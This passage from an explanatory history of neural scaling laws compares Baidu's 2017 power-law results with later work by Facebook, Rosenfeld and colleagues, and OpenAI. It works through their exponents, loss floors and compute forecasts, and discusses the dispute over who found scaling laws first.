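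A later case suggests how much the missing constant can matter. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted results from six Pythia language models of different sizes, with and without a constant floor. Including the floor nearly doubled the exponent and cut the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold. Those exponents describe scaling with model size rather than data, but the arithmetic is the same.

### How good is the evidence for power laws everywhere?

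The roughly straight lines were a substantial result because they appeared in text, images, sound and translation, with different networks and measures of error. Each line is also based on a series of separately trained models, not just two or three points. But the lines cover a smaller range than they appear to.

For both words and characters, the largest shard was 400 times the size of the smallest. The image shards ran from 1 to 800 pictures per category, but below about 25 the networks were only guessing, so the power law covers at most a 32-fold range. The true range is probably shorter. With the coefficient in the 2019 paper, the power law gives a top-1 error of 66 percent at 25 pictures per category, but the measured error there was only starting to fall from 99.9 percent. The measurements must therefore have started to follow the power law at somewhat more than 25 pictures per category.

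The word models have the opposite problem, because the fitted loss falls only from 5.32 to 3.58 while the data grows 400-fold. Other curves with the same endpoints stay close to the power law in between. The table compares the published power law with one that has a hypothetical floor of 1.5, and with a logarithm.

| Words of training text | Power law, exponent 0.066 | Power law, exponent 0.10, floor 1.5 | Logarithm |
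|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 million | 5.32 | 5.32 | 5.32 |
| 15 million | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.45 |
| 307 million | 3.58 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 77 billion | 2.49 | 2.69 | 1.98 |

At the middle of the measured range, the floor changes the loss by 1 percent and the logarithm changes it by 2 percent. Baidu's measurements might have been smooth enough to distinguish these curves, but the team did not compare them. Viering and Loog criticize the paper for considering no competing formula and not analyzing the goodness of fit. They also mention a study that fitted error rates with a floor and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, which they describe as steeper than Baidu's. Because those exponents are for error rates, they are more relevant to Baidu's results for images, speech and translation than to its language models.

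In the largest runs, the word models began to drift above the line at 10 percent of the Billion Word collection and the character models at 2 percent. The team attributed this to poor settings and searched harder for better ones. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it. Retuning was reasonable, since the goal was to find the best model for each shard and the retuned models were better. But the extra effort went to the points that missed the line, and the team used the line to judge when a model was good enough. Hestness and colleagues even recommend using departures from the power law to detect faults in training. Following that advice makes it hard to recognize a real bend, because the first sign of a floor looks just like a badly tuned model.

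The paper's title describes scaling as predictable, but the paper doesn't report the obvious test, which would have been to fit the line on the smaller shards, forecast the error on the largest, and then train that model. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, later argued that researchers should judge scaling fits by how well they extrapolate, not by how closely they match the points already measured.

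The team also did not see any real application reach its floor before they ran out of GPU memory. Language models were especially demanding. Patwary and colleagues, also at Baidu, explain that the tables that turn words into numbers made memory use grow with every GPU added, so training did not scale beyond a handful of GPUs, each with about 16 gigabytes. The 2017 measurements therefore stopped where computing power ran out, and they do not show how much further the lines continue.

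### Does architecture leave the slope alone?

The conclusion about architecture was the most surprising of the three, and its wording varies in confidence across the paper. In the abstract, improvements "do not appear to affect" the exponent. In the discussion, a change such as greater depth "might not improve" it. The conclusion appears without hedges in the final paragraph.

The comparisons behind it are few:

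- For words, the team compared LSTMs of two and four layers with a recurrent highway network.
- For speech, they compared Deep Speech 2 with a model that adds attention.
- For characters, they kept the architecture and changed the optimizer from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.
- For translation, they used one architecture, with and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
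- For images, every network was a ResNet.

The study therefore compared different architectures in only two fields, and all of those architectures were recurrent. It never compared a recurrent network with a convolutional one on the same task, and it did not include the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced six months earlier.

Within those limits, the exponents agree well. The two speech models decode their output in quite different ways, yet their exponents are 0.299 and 0.296. Adam lowered the loss of the character models by about 5 percent but changed the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. Adding two layers to the word LSTM raised the loss by about 1.5 percent at every size.

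The figures for the recurrent highway network are less consistent. The main text gives the word models' exponents as almost exactly the same, at 0.0656 give or take 1 percent, but the appendix lists 0.066 for the LSTM and 0.070 for the highway network, a difference of about 6 percent. Over a 400-fold increase in data, an extra 0.004 in the exponent lowers the loss by 2.4 percent, more than changing the LSTM's depth does. When slopes are this shallow and architectures this similar, a small difference in exponent can matter as much as the differences in coefficient that the paper emphasizes.

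Tuning complicates the claim further. Deep Speech 2's error drifted above the line on large training sets, while the larger attention models were easier to train and stayed closer to it. The team attributed this to poor optimization, not a difference in slope. But a developer limited to the available training methods would still see one curve flatten before the other. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, a 2020 study of image classifiers, instead takes Baidu's remarks about tuning as evidence that the benefit of more data depends on both the model and how well the optimizer works.

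Later tests of whether different models share an exponent had mixed results. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a translation study in which the exponent mostly stayed the same across architectures, and other studies in which it did not. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) found that on seven of eight datasets, a single exponent fitted nine methods almost as well as separate ones.

### How fast the best model grows

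The search at every shard also showed the size of the best network. Before the experiments, Hestness and colleagues expected this size to grow as the data to a power between 0.5 and 1. The 2019 paper explains these limits. The upper limit is 1 because a developer could simply store the dataset if the number of parameters had to grow faster than the data. The lower limit comes from theory, which caps what a network can learn at roughly its depth times its number of parameters, with a logarithmic factor. Loosely, that is no more than the square of the number of parameters, so the parameters must grow at least as fast as the square root of the data.

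| Models | Exponent for model size | Parameters needed for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Words, 2-layer LSTM and recurrent highway network | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| Words, 4-layer LSTM | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Characters, stochastic gradient descent | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Characters, Adam | 0.92 | 8.3 times |
| Images, ResNet | 0.573 | 3.7 times |
| Translation (published in 2019) | 0.68 | 4.8 times |
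| Speech (published in 2019) | 0.54 | 3.5 times |

All seven figures are below 1, which supports the conclusion that models can grow more slowly than their training sets, but they are much less stable than the exponents for error. Changing the optimizer of the character models barely affected how fast the loss fell, but it raised the exponent for model size from 0.78 to 0.92, and the networks trained with Adam needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. After a thousandfold increase in data, the best network would be about 220 times larger with an exponent of 0.78 and about 575 times larger with an exponent of 0.92. The number of layers in the word LSTM also mattered, so the best size depends on the training method and the network's design as well as on the data.

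Two features of the procedure may also have affected these figures. The team usually chose which model sizes to try on the next shard by assuming that size grows no faster than in proportion to the data, so the search was better able to find slow growth than fast growth. The team also removed regularization, which makes networks overfit more easily and so favors smaller ones on small shards. With regularization, the best sizes might have been larger and might have grown at a different rate.

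The speech exponent, 0.54, is the least reliable. In 2017 the team had tested too few sizes of speech model to consider the results meaningful, and published no exponent for them. The exponent appeared two years later, in the follow-up paper's table.

All of these exponents describe the best-fit model size for a given training set, not the compute-optimal allocation.

### From slopes to forecasts

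If architecture doesn't change the slope of the learning curve, small training sets are enough to pick the best design. Hestness and colleagues proposed this as a way to search for architectures with less computation, but they warned about the region where models do no better than guessing. Some badly initialized or badly tuned networks were still in that region on subsets of the data where other networks were well into the power-law region. A small test could therefore reject a good design because of poor initialization or tuning.

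The lines can also be used to estimate how much extra data would make up for a shortcut in training. Arithmetic with fewer digits makes training faster but can reduce accuracy, by as much as 20 percent in the paper's example. If that means an error 20 percent higher, a speech model with an exponent of 0.3 would need 1.8 times the data to make up the loss, and a word-level language model with an exponent of 0.066 would need about 16 times.

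In 2019 Hestness and colleagues used the lines to forecast how much data and how many parameters it would take to reach target error rates. They collected the targets from experts and earlier studies, and many were below human error rates.

| Field | Best result then | Target | Data needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times |
| Characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times |
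| Translation | 28% of tokens wrong | 12% | 750 times | 90 times |
| Speech | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times |
| Images | 19.4% top-1 error | 5% | 81 times | 12 times |

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Most of the data multipliers follow from the exponents and the required reductions in error. For translation, the error has to fall by a factor of 2.33, and 2.33^(1/0.128) is about 750. The speech multiplier of 33 is an exception, since the published exponent and error rates give about 20.

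These forecasts extend the lines far beyond the range of the experiments and leave out the floor. This omission is serious for language because the targets are close to estimates of the entropy of English, which is where a floor should be. On the straight line, reaching the target of 2.48 for words requires 77 billion words. A curve with a hypothetical floor of 1.5 fits the measured range almost as well, but requires about 510 billion. In translation, the curve with a floor of 20.5 percent never reaches the target of 12 percent.

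The forecast for computing time assumed recurrent networks in every field except images. Training an LSTM of 23.8 billion parameters on a single pass through the 77 billion words would have taken about 84 years on one high-end processor of the time. The team cut the estimate to about a week by shrinking part of the network and spreading the work over 2,048 processors. They urged chip designers to pay more attention to recurrent networks, which transformers were already replacing.

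## 2018 and 2019: joint laws for data and model size, and who took notice

Baidu's straight lines connect the best results from many networks, so a developer can't use them to predict how much another million images would improve one particular network. A small network might gain almost nothing, while a large one might gain a lot. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at Facebook and Google showed how strongly the value of data depends on the network, and Rosenfeld and colleagues put data and model size into a single formula.

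### Large networks gain more from large datasets

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained image networks at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos, more than ten times as many images as Google had used a year earlier. Users had already added the hashtags, so nobody had to label the photos. Training a 193-million-parameter network on the full set took 336 graphics processors about 22 days. The team then tested how well the networks classified ImageNet photos.

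Between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion photos, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photos, as it had in Google's study. It also rose faster for larger networks, which was a new finding. With ImageNet alone, accuracy stalled at about 79.6 percent, and making the network larger barely helped. Networks first trained on 940 million Instagram photos reached 84.2 percent with 193 million parameters, 85.1 percent with 466 million, and a record 85.4 percent with 829 million.

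The gains were uneven. Between 1 billion and 3.5 billion photos, accuracy fell below the logarithmic trend on two harder versions of ImageNet, although it was still far below 100 percent. On the standard ImageNet test, networks trained on 1,500 hashtags that matched its categories did better than networks trained on twice as many photos with a broader set of hashtags. Showing the network rare hashtags more often added 5 to 6 points. At locating people's joints in a picture, networks trained on hashtags scored 65.3, against 67.0 for networks trained on ImageNet.

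Another complication is that a network can grow in depth (more layers), width (more channels in each layer) or resolution (input images with more pixels). *EfficientNet* (2019), by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google, showed that accuracy soon levels off if only the width increases. Widening helped much more when the depth and resolution were also greater.

Tan and Le therefore tied all three to one setting. Each step up multiplies the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the resolution by 1.15. Compute grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. This strengthened the case for scale, since a fixed recipe could turn extra compute into accuracy without a new design. It also gave another reason to distrust plateaus, because a curve can flatten when a team enlarges only one part of the network. But the recipe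 didn't include a forecast of the error.

### A formula with both sizes in it

Rosenfeld and colleagues started from the observation that if only the dataset or only the network grows, the error levels off at a value that depends on the size of the other. The simplest formula with this property is the sum of a power law in the amount of data, a power law in the number of parameters, and a constant for the error that remains however large both become.

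This sum grows without limit as the data or the network shrinks, but a real classifier can't do much worse than guessing. The researchers therefore put the sum through a second function that levels off at the guessing error. With the constants they fitted to ResNets on ImageNet, the formula is

s = m^(−0.75) + 0.76 × p^(−0.61) + 3.63

error = 99.9% × s / √(s² + 18.5²)

where m is the amount of data and p the number of parameters. The paper doesn't state the units, but the constants give sensible error rates if m and p are fractions of the full dataset (1.28 million images) and the full network (25.5 million parameters). When s is far above 18.5, the error is close to the guessing level of 99.9 percent. When s is far below 18.5, the error is nearly proportional to s and follows the power laws down to the floor. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this second function for convenience and had no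 theory behind it.

Suppose a developer has an eighth of the images and a network with a sixteenth of the parameters. The data term is 8^0.75, or 4.76, and the model term is 0.76 × 16^0.61, or 4.12. Adding 3.63 gives an s of 12.51, for which the formula gives an error of 56 percent. The table shows how much the developer would gain by enlarging the dataset, the network or both.

| Images | Parameters | Data term | Model term | Error |
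|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 1.6 million | 4.76 | 4.12 | 56% |
| 1.28 million | 1.6 million | 1.00 | 4.12 | 43% |
| 160,000 | 25.5 million | 4.76 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 1.28 million | 25.5 million | 1.00 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 10.2 million | 25.5 million | 0.21 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 10.2 million | 408 million | 0.21 | 0.14 | 21% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 19% |

With unlimited data, the small network's error would level off at 39 percent, about twice the formula's floor. The formula also reproduces the pattern in the Instagram study, where larger networks gained more from extra data. Going from an eighth of the images to all of them cuts the error by 13 percentage points with the small network and 16 with the large one.

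### How well the formula forecast larger runs

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three text collections, using 42 to 49 combinations of data and model size for each. They used several kinds of convolutional network for images, LSTMs for the two smaller text collections, and a transformer for the largest, 100 million words of Wikipedia. They kept settings such as the learning rate the same at every size, which avoided Baidu's compute-intensive search but probably left some networks poorly tuned.

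When they fitted the formula to some of the combinations and predicted the rest, the relative errors averaged under 1 percent, with a standard deviation under 5 percent. Extrapolation is a harder test, which Baidu had not reported. For ImageNet, they fitted the formula only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the images, then predicted the larger runs. The predictions missed by 4.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. For a network with an actual error of 28 percent, a miss of 4.5 percent is just over one percentage point.

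On the Wikipedia text, the average prediction error was 0.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percent. These percentages make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because most of the loss is a floor that more data or parameters can't remove. With the published constants, the full transformer has a loss of 3.54 and the floor is 3.19, so 1.7 percent of the loss is about a sixth of the 0.35 that could still be removed. Extrapolation failed on three small image datasets where the smallest runs did little better than guessing.

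The ImageNet fit helps explain why Baidu's exponents were so far below the theoretical ones. Baidu measured an exponent of 0.309 for ImageNet, while the data exponent in the joint formula is 0.75. But if the network is large enough that its size doesn't matter, the formula's error falls with an average slope of 0.32 between 40 and 800 images per category, which is most of the range Baidu measured. The slope changes only from 0.36 in the lower half of that interval to 0.27 in the upper half, so the bend would be easy to miss. The two exponents can therefore describe nearly the same curve, and most of the difference between them comes from the choice of formula.

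The formula's floor of 19 percent error is less trustworthy. Rosenfeld and colleagues defined the floor as an error intrinsic to the dataset, but the Instagram networks had already reached an ImageNet error of 14.6 percent. The 19 percent is therefore better read as the limit of one kind of network, trained in one way on one source of images.

The two studies also differ on how fast networks should grow with the data. In the joint formula, a larger network always reduces error a little, so there is no best-fit size. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested no longer enlarging the network once the model term is much smaller than the data term, for example a tenth of it. On ImageNet, the network size at that point grows as the data to the power 1.23, so ten times the data calls for 17 times the parameters. Baidu's search gave 3.7 times for the same increase in data. The two studies define the target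 size differently, and Baidu's figure also reflects overfitting, which Rosenfeld and colleagues saw on one dataset but their formula can't describe.

They also used the formula to derive a compute-optimal allocation. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, compute is proportional to m × p. Reaching a given error then takes the least compute when the model term is a fixed multiple of the data term. With their constants for the Wikipedia text, ten times the compute should go toward 3.7 times the parameters and 2.7 times the data. They offered this as an example of how the formula could be used and didn't test it with new training runs.

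### How the 2019 projections turned out

Hestness and colleagues published their forecasts the same month, September 2019. The table gives dataset and model sizes in absolute terms, and training times on one high-end processor of the day, assuming unlimited memory.

| Field | Data | Parameters | Time for one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 77 billion words | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
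| Characters | 3.4 trillion characters | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 97 billion word pieces | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 14 billion characters | 727 million | 93 days |
| Images | 103 million images | 732 million | 84 days |

Developers of language models soon passed these sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Baidu's own ERNIE 5.5 Flash, released free of charge in 2026, has 280 billion. *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that the model uses 14 billion of these for each token and that Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The largest of the 2019 projections, the character model in the table with its 9,600 years of training, would have needed a similar amount, about 4 ×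 10^24.

Hestness and colleagues were right that language would demand far more computing than speech or images. It is harder to say whether models reached the projected losses, such as 2.48 per word on one text collection, because newer models divide text into different tokens and developers test them on different text.

Baidu's image projection looks wrong, and evidence against it was available when the company made it. It expected a top-1 error of 5 percent from 103 million images and 732 million parameters. The largest network trained on Instagram images had 829 million parameters and used 940 million images, and its error was 14.6 percent. Baidu's line gives 2.5 percent for that many images.

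The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a network learns less from a hashtag than from a careful label. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) notes that some tags, such as #repost, have nothing to do with what is in the picture, and that users leave many objects untagged. ImageNet's own labels are also imperfect. Mahajan and colleagues asked five people to judge one network's apparent mistakes and accepted any answer that at least four of them approved, but the network's error was still 9.6 percent. Hashtags may explain part of the remaining gap, but a straight line with no floor was likely to be too optimistic at such low error rates anyway.

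### From Baidu to OpenAI

Two researchers connect Baidu's work to OpenAI's research on language models. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote Baidu's Deep Speech 2 and OpenAI's 2020 paper on language models. Heewoo Jun co-wrote Baidu's 2017 study and the later 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers extended their results to images, video and mathematics.

Amodei has described the first link in several interviews. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he recalled adding layers to Baidu's speech networks, training them for longer and giving them new data, and seeing "very consistent patterns". He at first assumed that these were specific to speech, then saw them again in robotics and in a system that played the video game Dota. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that the "very smooth trends" at Baidu "had a big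 impact on me".

These are recollections from years later, and they vary. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei says he became convinced about scaling between 2014 and 2017, when the first results from OpenAI's GPT-1 suggested that language was the best place to apply it. In *Improving AI*, an interview by the venture capital firm a16z, he instead says that confidence that scaling would hold came with GPT-2 in 2019.

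The lesson Amodei took from Baidu was also fairly general. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast, although the Deep Speech 2 paper did include a measured learning curve. Amodei had left Baidu by 2016, before the four-field study appeared. Baidu concluded in that study that architecture does not change the slope, but in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei expected an LSTM's slope to differ from a transformer's.

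Jun had worked on the measurements but was not an author of OpenAI's first scaling paper. That paper's references are the clearest evidence that the measurements reached OpenAI. The paper cites both Baidu papers, describing them as perhaps the closest earlier work, along with EfficientNet and the joint formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues. So OpenAI's researchers knew of the earlier results by January 2020, but the citations don't show whether those results shaped the experiments or the researchers found them after the experiments had begun.

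### Who found scaling laws first?

Amodei's 2024 interview revived a debate over whether Baidu had worked out the theoretical basis of large models before OpenAI, which usually gets the credit. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a news article, describes this debate. It continued in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026), a Chinese report on the listing, traces the idea of scaling laws to Amodei's time at Baidu.

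The publication dates support those who credit Baidu. Its speech team published a power law for data in 2015, and its study of four fields came out in 2017, two years before OpenAI's paper. Greg Diamos, who worked on both of Baidu's later papers, told Big Technology that scaling laws were "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life".

Amodei, giving OpenAI's side in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, says that the early-2020 paper "first showed it for language". That is literally incorrect, because Baidu had published power laws for the loss of word and character models in 2017. The claim is more accurate for what OpenAI added. Its paper studied large transformers, treated compute as a third quantity alongside data and model size, and used it to decide how large a model to train, which Baidu's 2017 paper had left open.

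*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review by a former OpenAI researcher, covers early work on predicting loss before turning to OpenAI's 2020 paper. Presenting the history in this order is more accurate than describing it as a contest between two companies. Theorists had derived power-law learning curves by 1992, and Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of them at universities, published a joint formula for data and model size about four months before OpenAI published its own.

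## 2020: transformer language models compared with the 2017 results

Baidu's 2017 results implied that, in later language models, the loss on whole words should fall as a power law with an exponent of 0.066, and the best-fit model size should grow as the data to the power 0.69. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements on transformers that test both predictions. The loss again followed a power law, but the exponent was 0.095. They also concluded that models should grow faster than their training sets, the opposite of what Baidu had found.

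### What the OpenAI team trained

The training text came from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It held about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. The team trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. These parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, because the loss followed a cleaner trend without them.

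| What grows | Conditions | Exponent | Loss left after tenfold growth | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ample data, training close to convergence | 0.076 | 84% | 9,100 times |
| Data | One large model, training until the test loss stops falling | 0.095 | 80% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | Best model size for each budget | 0.050 | 89% | 1 million times |

The data exponent comes from a single network with 36 layers and about 700 million parameters. Dropout and early stopping kept it from memorizing the smaller training sets. Baidu had instead searched for the best network size at every training-set size, without regularization.

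"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes trends over six to eight orders of magnitude in model size and compute, but a little over two in data, about the same as the 400-fold range of Baidu's word models. The OpenAI measurements do follow the trend to much larger datasets, since the largest training set had about 50 times as many words as Baidu's.

The team also compared power laws with other formulas, a step that critics had found missing from the 2017 study. Power laws fitted much better than logarithms, although the team judged this by eye. The fits leave out one-layer models, which sat off the line, and the largest models, which had not finished training. According to the paper, including them makes little difference.

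### One formula for data and model size

Like Rosenfeld and colleagues four months earlier, the OpenAI team put data and model size into a single formula. With their fitted constants, it is

loss = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and the loss falls with model size at an exponent of 0.738 × 0.103, or 0.076. With an unlimited model, the first term disappears and the loss falls with data at an exponent of 0.103.

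For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 220 million tokens, the first term is about 19,000 and the second about 82,000. Their sum raised to the power 0.103 gives a loss of 3.28. The table shows how much a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the loss for models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Loss with 220 million tokens | Loss with 22 billion tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
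| 10 million | 3.49 | 3.29 | 6% |
| 100 million | 3.28 | 2.77 | 15% |
| 1 billion | 3.22 | 2.37 | 26% |

Larger networks gain more from extra data, as in Facebook's Instagram study. The formula fitted well except on the smallest training set, where one pass through the data took 40 updates.

The formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts zero loss for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because it lacks the minimum loss included in the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues accept that zero loss is impossible, but they saw no sign of the curve levelling off.

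The formula's data exponent, 0.103, is a little larger than the 0.095 in the first table, probably because of the network's fixed size. For a network of 700 million parameters, the formula gives an average slope of 0.093 between 22 million and 2.2 billion tokens, because by the end of that range the network's size has begun to limit the improvement from more data.

### Compute, and stopping early

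Unlike Baidu, the OpenAI team also measured how low a loss a fixed compute budget could buy. They started from a formula for the loss during training, when fresh data is plentiful:

loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of parameter updates. With a fixed budget, a larger model lowers the first term but leaves compute for fewer updates, which raises the second. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel, which happens when the second term is 0.077/0.76, or about 10 percent, of the first. The best use of a fixed budget is therefore to stop training while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach.

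Researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving, which "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" takes to mean within 2 percent of the loss it would eventually reach. The paper's alternative was to train a model 2.7 times as large and stop at 10 percent above its eventual loss. This changed the usual practice and reaches the same loss with about an eighth of the updates and 65 percent less compute.

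With ten times the compute, a model should then have 5.4 times the parameters and train on only 1.9 times the data. The exponent of 0.050 also includes a correction for batch size, since very large batches waste some computation. Without the correction, the exponent is 0.057.

### The two sets of exponents side by side

A hundred times more data cuts the loss by 26 percent with Baidu's exponent and by 35 percent with OpenAI's. Baidu's figure is fairly close to OpenAI's, considering that it came from recurrent networks rather than transformers and from a different text collection. The theoretical exponent of 0.5 would give a 90 percent cut, which is much further from OpenAI's figure.

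Baidu published no exponent for compute, but its other two exponents imply one. If model size grows as the data to the power 0.69, and compute is proportional to data times model size, then compute grows as the data to the power 1.69. The loss therefore falls with compute at an exponent of 0.066/1.69, or 0.039. Hestness and colleagues' 2019 projection for word models implies nearly the same exponent, 0.040.

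OpenAI measured 0.050. The gap of 0.011 looks small, but the compute needed to reach a target depends on 1 divided by the exponent, and that number is itself a power:

compute multiplier = (old loss / new loss)^(1/exponent)

| Cut in loss | Compute needed at 0.039 | Compute needed at 0.050 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 times | 8 times | 1.8 |
| 25% | 1,600 times | 320 times | 5 |
| 50% | 51 million times | 1 million times | 49 |

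A developer who relied on the 2017 figures would have planned for nearly twice the compute needed for a small improvement and about fifty times the compute needed to halve the loss. Even the correction for batch size makes a large difference when halving the loss, which would take about 190,000 times the compute with the uncorrected exponent of 0.057, instead of a million times.

Part of the gap comes from early stopping, which Baidu did not consider. OpenAI's joint formula can isolate this part because it also shows what it would take to halve the loss if a developer trained each model fully and added enough data to prevent overfitting.

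| Way of halving the loss | Data | Parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's best-fit sizes | 36,000 times | 1,400 times | 51 million times |
| OpenAI's joint formula, full training | 840 times | 9,100 times | 8 million times |
| OpenAI's compute-optimal allocation | 42 times | 25,000 times | 1 million times |

The first two rows are the fairer comparison. They correspond to compute exponents of 0.039 and 0.044, which are close to the measured 0.050, but partly by luck. By OpenAI's measurements, Baidu's figures imply far too much data and far too few parameters, and the two errors partly cancel when multiplied. Correcting only the data exponent, to 0.103, and keeping Baidu's rule for model size would have given a compute exponent of 0.061, which is as far above the measured value as 0.039 is below it.

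The relationship in the last row can't hold indefinitely either. Once data limits the model, 42 times as much data cuts the loss by only about 30 percent. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws for data and compute contradicted each other. They calculated that the two trends would meet at roughly 10^24 operations, with about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 per token, though each figure could be off by a factor of ten. They suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. Training Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash took about three times the 10^24 operations at which they expected the trends to meet.

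### What could have moved the data exponent

Baidu counted words and OpenAI counted tokens, but this can't explain the difference between their exponents, 0.066 and 0.095. Converting words to tokens, at 1.4 tokens per word in OpenAI's text, multiplies the power law's coefficient by a constant and doesn't change the exponent. Reporting the loss per token instead of per word has the same effect.

To save computation, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with one "unknown" symbol. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting a text differently preserves its total entropy if the split is reversible. Merging thousands of rare words into one symbol is not reversible, so it makes the task easier. The losses are consistent with this. At 100 million words of training text, Baidu's line gives a loss of about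 3.9 per word, and OpenAI's, converted to words, gives about 4.8, even though transformers are the stronger models.

It is harder to say whether an easier task also has a different slope. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that predicts each token from the one before. It finds that vocabulary size can affect the scaling when a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of English. But that result is about the model's width, so it can't be used to correct Baidu's data exponent.

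The type of text could explain the whole gap. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. They describe this decay as n^(−β). A model can learn from a link only if the link stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. More data therefore lets the model use tokens further back, up to a distance that grows as the number of training tokens to the power 1/(2β).

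The second property is how much a longer context helps. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the context length, the loss should fall as a power of the dataset size, with exponent γ/(2β).

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

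The researchers trained transformers on each collection, and the models improved at about the predicted rate. The two exponents differ by 0.044, a larger gap than the one between Baidu's and OpenAI's, although the margin of error for WikiText is 0.025.

This theory could also explain Baidu's shallow slope. Baidu's team shuffled its sentences, so the text before the current sentence gave the model very little useful information. OpenAI's transformers could use up to 1,024 tokens of the same web page. If extra data helps mainly by making more distant words useful, a model that can use little beyond the current sentence should stop benefiting from extra data sooner. Nobody appears to have tested this on Baidu's data.

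The structure of the data can greatly change the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues generated artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before, using a vocabulary the same size as OpenAI's. Transformers trained on it had a data exponent of about 0.98, ten times OpenAI's figure. Fitting a floor tends to raise exponents, but when the same researchers refitted the Pythia models with a floor, the exponents only doubled, so most of the tenfold difference must come from the text.

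The exponent for model size seems to depend much less on the text used for testing than on the text used for training. OpenAI's models, all trained on the same web pages, improved with almost the same exponent on books and Wikipedia as on the web pages.

Neither study fitted a loss floor, and including one can change the exponent a great deal. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of a fixed size, with over a billion parameters, on up to a trillion bytes of text. Their fit includes a floor and gives an exponent of 0.50 for a token model. They fitted loss against compute, which is proportional to data when model size is fixed. Some of the floor reflects the model's limited size, so 0.50 isn't a corrected version of OpenAI's 0.095.

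A floor in the loss doesn't easily explain by itself why OpenAI's slope was steeper. A floor flattens a curve more as the data grows, and OpenAI measured further along the curve than Baidu. To explain the difference, the floor would have to make up a larger share of Baidu's loss than of OpenAI's, which is possible because isolated sentences are harder to predict than continuous text.

The last possible explanation for the different exponents is the architecture. Baidu measured 0.066 with recurrent networks and OpenAI measured 0.095 with transformers, but so much else changed between the two studies that these numbers can't isolate the effect of architecture. OpenAI also trained LSTMs on the same text as its transformers, and those runs are better evidence.

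### The near match with character models

The exponent for Baidu's character models, 0.094, looks like an almost perfect prediction of OpenAI's 0.095, but the match is probably a coincidence.

Counting a token model's data in characters would not change its exponent, but training a model to predict characters can change the exponent, because that is a different task with many more and much easier predictions. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained both kinds of transformer on the same text and measured both losses in bits per byte.

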